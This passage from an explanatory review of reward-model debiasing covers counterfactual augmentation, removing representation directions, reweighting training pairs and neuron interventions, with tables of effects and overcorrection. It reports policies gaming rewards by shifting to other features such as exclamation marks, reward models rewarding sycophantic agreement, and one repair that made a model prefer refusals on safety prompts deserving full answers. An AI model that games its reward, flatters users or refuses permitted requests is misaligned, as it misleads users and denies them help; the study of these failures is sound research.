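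The researchers' repair, counterfactual data augmentation, creates new pairs in which only the rejected answer has the attribute. For jargon, for example, they found training pairs in which neither answer had any and used GPT-4o to add some to the rejected answer. The new pair ranks the original chosen answer above the rewritten one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute and trained the reward models further on them. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from drifting too far from natural text.

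These pairs don't isolate the attribute, because the answer with the added jargon was already the worse one. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0, the rejected one scores 1.0, and jargon adds 0.5. The chosen answer then leads by 0.5 in the new pair. Training will widen that lead, but it can do so by making the model reward jargon less or give more weight to any other difference between the two answers. Comparing the chosen answer with a jargon-filled copy of itself would leave jargon as the only difference. Someone would then have to confirm that readers prefer the plain copy.

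Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | How often the models preferred the edited version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
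| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average improvement, since the other three rows add up to a small increase in disagreement. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the before and after results as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

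A reward model can agree with readers more often without getting better at recognising which answers they dislike. Readers preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9 percent of pairs, so a model that rejects jargon more often will match them more often, even if it picks the pairs at random. If the models' choices were unrelated to readers', lowering their preference for jargon from 47.5 to 21.7 percent would by itself cut disagreement by 15.0 points, and the actual fall was 17.0. For length, the same calculation gives a fall of 5.0 points, and the actual fall was 3.4. The reward models learned to penalise jargon and length more, but there is little sign that they learned to distinguish useful technical terms from needless ones.

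Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain this as overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models preferred lists exactly as often as readers did, and agreeable answers slightly less often, but the new pairs taught them to reject both anyway. The intervals include zero, so the rises could be noise, but we would expect such rises after training against an attribute that readers like.

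### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues leave the training data alone and change what happens when the reward model scores an answer. Just before the output layer, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long vector of numbers, h. The researchers average h over verbose solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that should stand for verbosity. They then replace h with

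h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, h′ has no component along p. If the output layer is linear, so that the reward is w · h plus a constant, an edit that used to change the reward by Δr now changes it by

Δr − α(p · Δh)(w · p),

where Δh is the edit's effect on h. The correction therefore removes whatever part of the reward change runs along p, and everything depends on whether p contains only the unwanted attribute.

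In an invented example, h has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the reward is 2 × correctness + 0.5 × length. Padding raises length by 1, and an error lowers correctness by 1.

| Direction removed | Reward change from padding | Reward change from an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| Length only: (0, 1) | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Length mixed with correctness: (0.6, 0.8) | −0.78 | −1.04 |

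If the longer examples were also more often correct, the direction would mix length with correctness. Removing such a mixed direction turns a mild reward for padding into a larger penalty and halves the penalty for errors. Fein and colleagues guarded against this by computing both averages from correct solutions to the same problem.

The table shows some of their results, including tests of whether a reward model's accuracy depends on the order of the possible answers in the prompt.

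| What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length: how often AllenAI's model prefers a verbose correct solution to a wrong one | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Hedging: loss of accuracy when only the correct answer has a hedge, average of five models | 22.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Option order: spread of DeBERTa's accuracy across four positions, school mathematics | 27.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Option order: the same for the Llama-based Skywork model | 7.6 points | 7.7 points |
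| Agreement: how often AllenAI's model sides with a mistaken user, school mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Agreement: how often it adopts a correct suggestion after getting the question wrong | 96.3% | 27.6% |

The method worked for length and hedging, and for option order in some models. The hedging result is the most encouraging because the correction did more than shift a general preference. Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of a correct answer on almost every MMLU question, whether or not it had ranked the question correctly. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version on 65.4 percent of the questions it had got right and 33.7 percent of those it had got wrong. The model apparently had some information about which answers it could recognise as correct, which the blanket penalty for hedging had hidden.

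The correction did not fix sycophancy. The researchers built p by contrasting answers that agree with a user's suggestion with answers that disagree, so removing it reduced both helpful and harmful agreement. On the BigBench questions, the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B went from siding with mistaken users in 36.5 percent of cases to 16.0 percent. But its rate of adopting correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent, so an auditor who tested only false suggestions would have wrongly counted the correction as a success.

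Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to linear correction, but the evidence for this is weaker. A linear classifier could detect the style with a score of 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, and removing one direction lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.62. A single direction therefore seems to capture most of this bias.

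The strength α of the correction also matters. In the test of confidence labels, the correlation between the Qwen3-8B model's preferred label and its ability to answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, fully removing the preference for confident labels cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that preference had carried useful information.

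### Repairs at other points

Two other papers, *DynaCF* and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang and colleagues), change how much each training pair counts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's architecture. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) adjusts individual neurons while the model scores an answer. The studies used different reward models and tests, so the results in the table don't show which method works best.

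| Source | What it changes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *DynaCF* | Weights of training pairs, recalculated during training | RM-Bench Hard accuracy rises from 41.3% to 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights of training pairs, calculated once before retraining | RM-Bench Hard accuracy rises from 42.4% to 56.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | The part of the representation that determines the score | Accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics datasets rises from 83.0% to 85.6% |
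| Shinoda and colleagues | Activations of fewer than 2% of neurons | A policy's length-adjusted win rate rises from 37.5% to 41.9% |

*DynaCF* builds an edit test into training. Simple rules alter surface features of the chosen answer, such as its formatting or stock phrases, and the method measures how much the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead shifts by 0.3 without changing sign, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.7. A change of sign lowers the weight further, to a minimum of 0.1. Accuracy on Easy pairs stayed at about 91 percent, so the gain on Hard pairs did not come from the model starting to penalize rich style. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5 percent, below that of ordinary training, probably because the model had not yet learned the biases that the test was meant to detect.

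Wang and colleagues estimate how much each training pair contributes to a benchmark result. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and check whether the copies that fit a given pair better also do better on one part of RM-Bench. They then solve for the training-pair weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones. About 5 percent of training pairs get negative weights, which they implement by swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

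Yang and colleagues' reward model splits its representation into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second output layer is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. To test the design, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data from the same source, with the phrase added at random, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much simpler than agreement with a mistaken user.

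Shinoda and colleagues find neurons whose activity tracks one of five countable features, such as length, exclamation marks or bold text, and set each one to its median value. This changed Hard accuracy on RM-Bench only slightly, raising it by 1.9 points for a reward model called GRM and lowering it by 0.8 for FsfairX. The policies trained on the resulting preferences still improved in most comparisons, according to an LLM judge. Reduced bias does not easily explain the improvement for FsfairX, because the corrected model chose the longer answer in about 63 percent of cases, as often as before.

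### When the sign reverses

Overcorrection is easiest to see when a reward change switches sign. Fein et al. and Shinoda et al. both tested an existing method that subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. The RM-Bench results come from Shinoda et al.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
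| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The subtraction almost closed the gap between Easy and Hard pairs for GRM but reversed it for FsfairX, so the corrected FsfairX does better when the wrong answer has the richer style. The average is the same to one decimal place, but a developer who looked only at Hard accuracy would report a gain of 30 points.

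Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal within prompts. The subtraction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to many prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the Qwen3-8B model's correlation went from 0.07 to −0.14. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation does not matter for it.

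A reversal can also occur in one kind of prompt without showing in the overall results. Wang and colleagues' retrained model still did better on Easy pairs than on Hard ones across RM-Bench as a whole. But on safety prompts that deserve a proper answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9 to 89.1. The correct answer to these prompts is a full reply, and the wrong one is a refusal, usually a short one. The researchers traced much of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this by experiment. When they set separate targets for each kind of prompt, Hard accuracy rose by less, 10.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6.

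### Running the audit again

The developer should write the plan for the second audit before starting the repair, and should include expected signs and tolerance bands as in the first. The invented results below are for a reward model that the developer trained on pairs in which one language model had padded the losing answer.

| Edit | Expected sign | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
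| Padding by the same language model | Down or not at all | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Padding by a different language model | Down or not at all | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Repeated sentences, inserted by a script | Down or not at all | +0.35 | +0.28 |
| A missing step that readers need | Up | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| One factual error | Down | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| A compliment | Down or not at all | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The original check now passes, but the reward model has mainly learned to recognise one rewriter's habits. Padding from other sources still raises the reward, and a useful addition now lowers it. The penalty for errors has nearly halved, and compliments raise the reward more than they did before. The developer would have missed these problems if they had repeated only the check in the first row.

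In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o used the same rewriting instructions to add the attributes to both the new training pairs and the test answers. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-4o's way of adding jargon or vagueness. Testing with edits made by people, scripts and language models from other developers would show how much.

Fein and colleagues tested their hedging correction more extensively on unfamiliar material. They found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed which answer the reward model preferred, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The correction evidently applies to more than the single phrase used to build it, though the ratings don't show whether the extra doubt was justified.

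After a reward model is corrected for one attribute, other attributes need testing too, because a policy may learn to raise its reward through them instead. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments with GRM, subtracting a fixed penalty for length shortened a Gemma policy's answers from 1,538 to 1,194 characters on average, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. With FsfairX, the penalty shortened the answers and left exclamation marks unchanged, so this substitution doesn't always happen.

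A repair can also change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, but accuracy barely changed. If padding had added 0.4 points before the repair and 0.1 after, its effect relative to that gap would be about the same. Before comparing reward changes, the developer should measure the spread of scores within prompts again. The developer should also adjust the penalty coefficient β in later training, because smaller reward gaps have less influence on the policy.

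The second audit should also measure general accuracy, to check that the corrections haven't caused broad damage. Fein and colleagues' corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, which met their condition of losing less than 5 points. That limit is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Averages over reward models can also mislead. In best-of-64 selection on school mathematics, their length correction raised mean accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but most of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while none of the other four models changed by more than 0.2.

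Each round of repair leaves less independent evidence for testing the model. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set their training weights and to report results, so those results show that the method can reach a chosen target but are weaker evidence about style in general. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so they call it a validation benchmark, not a held-out test. A developer who expects several rounds should set aside prompts, rewriters and human judgements that nobody looks at until the final round.
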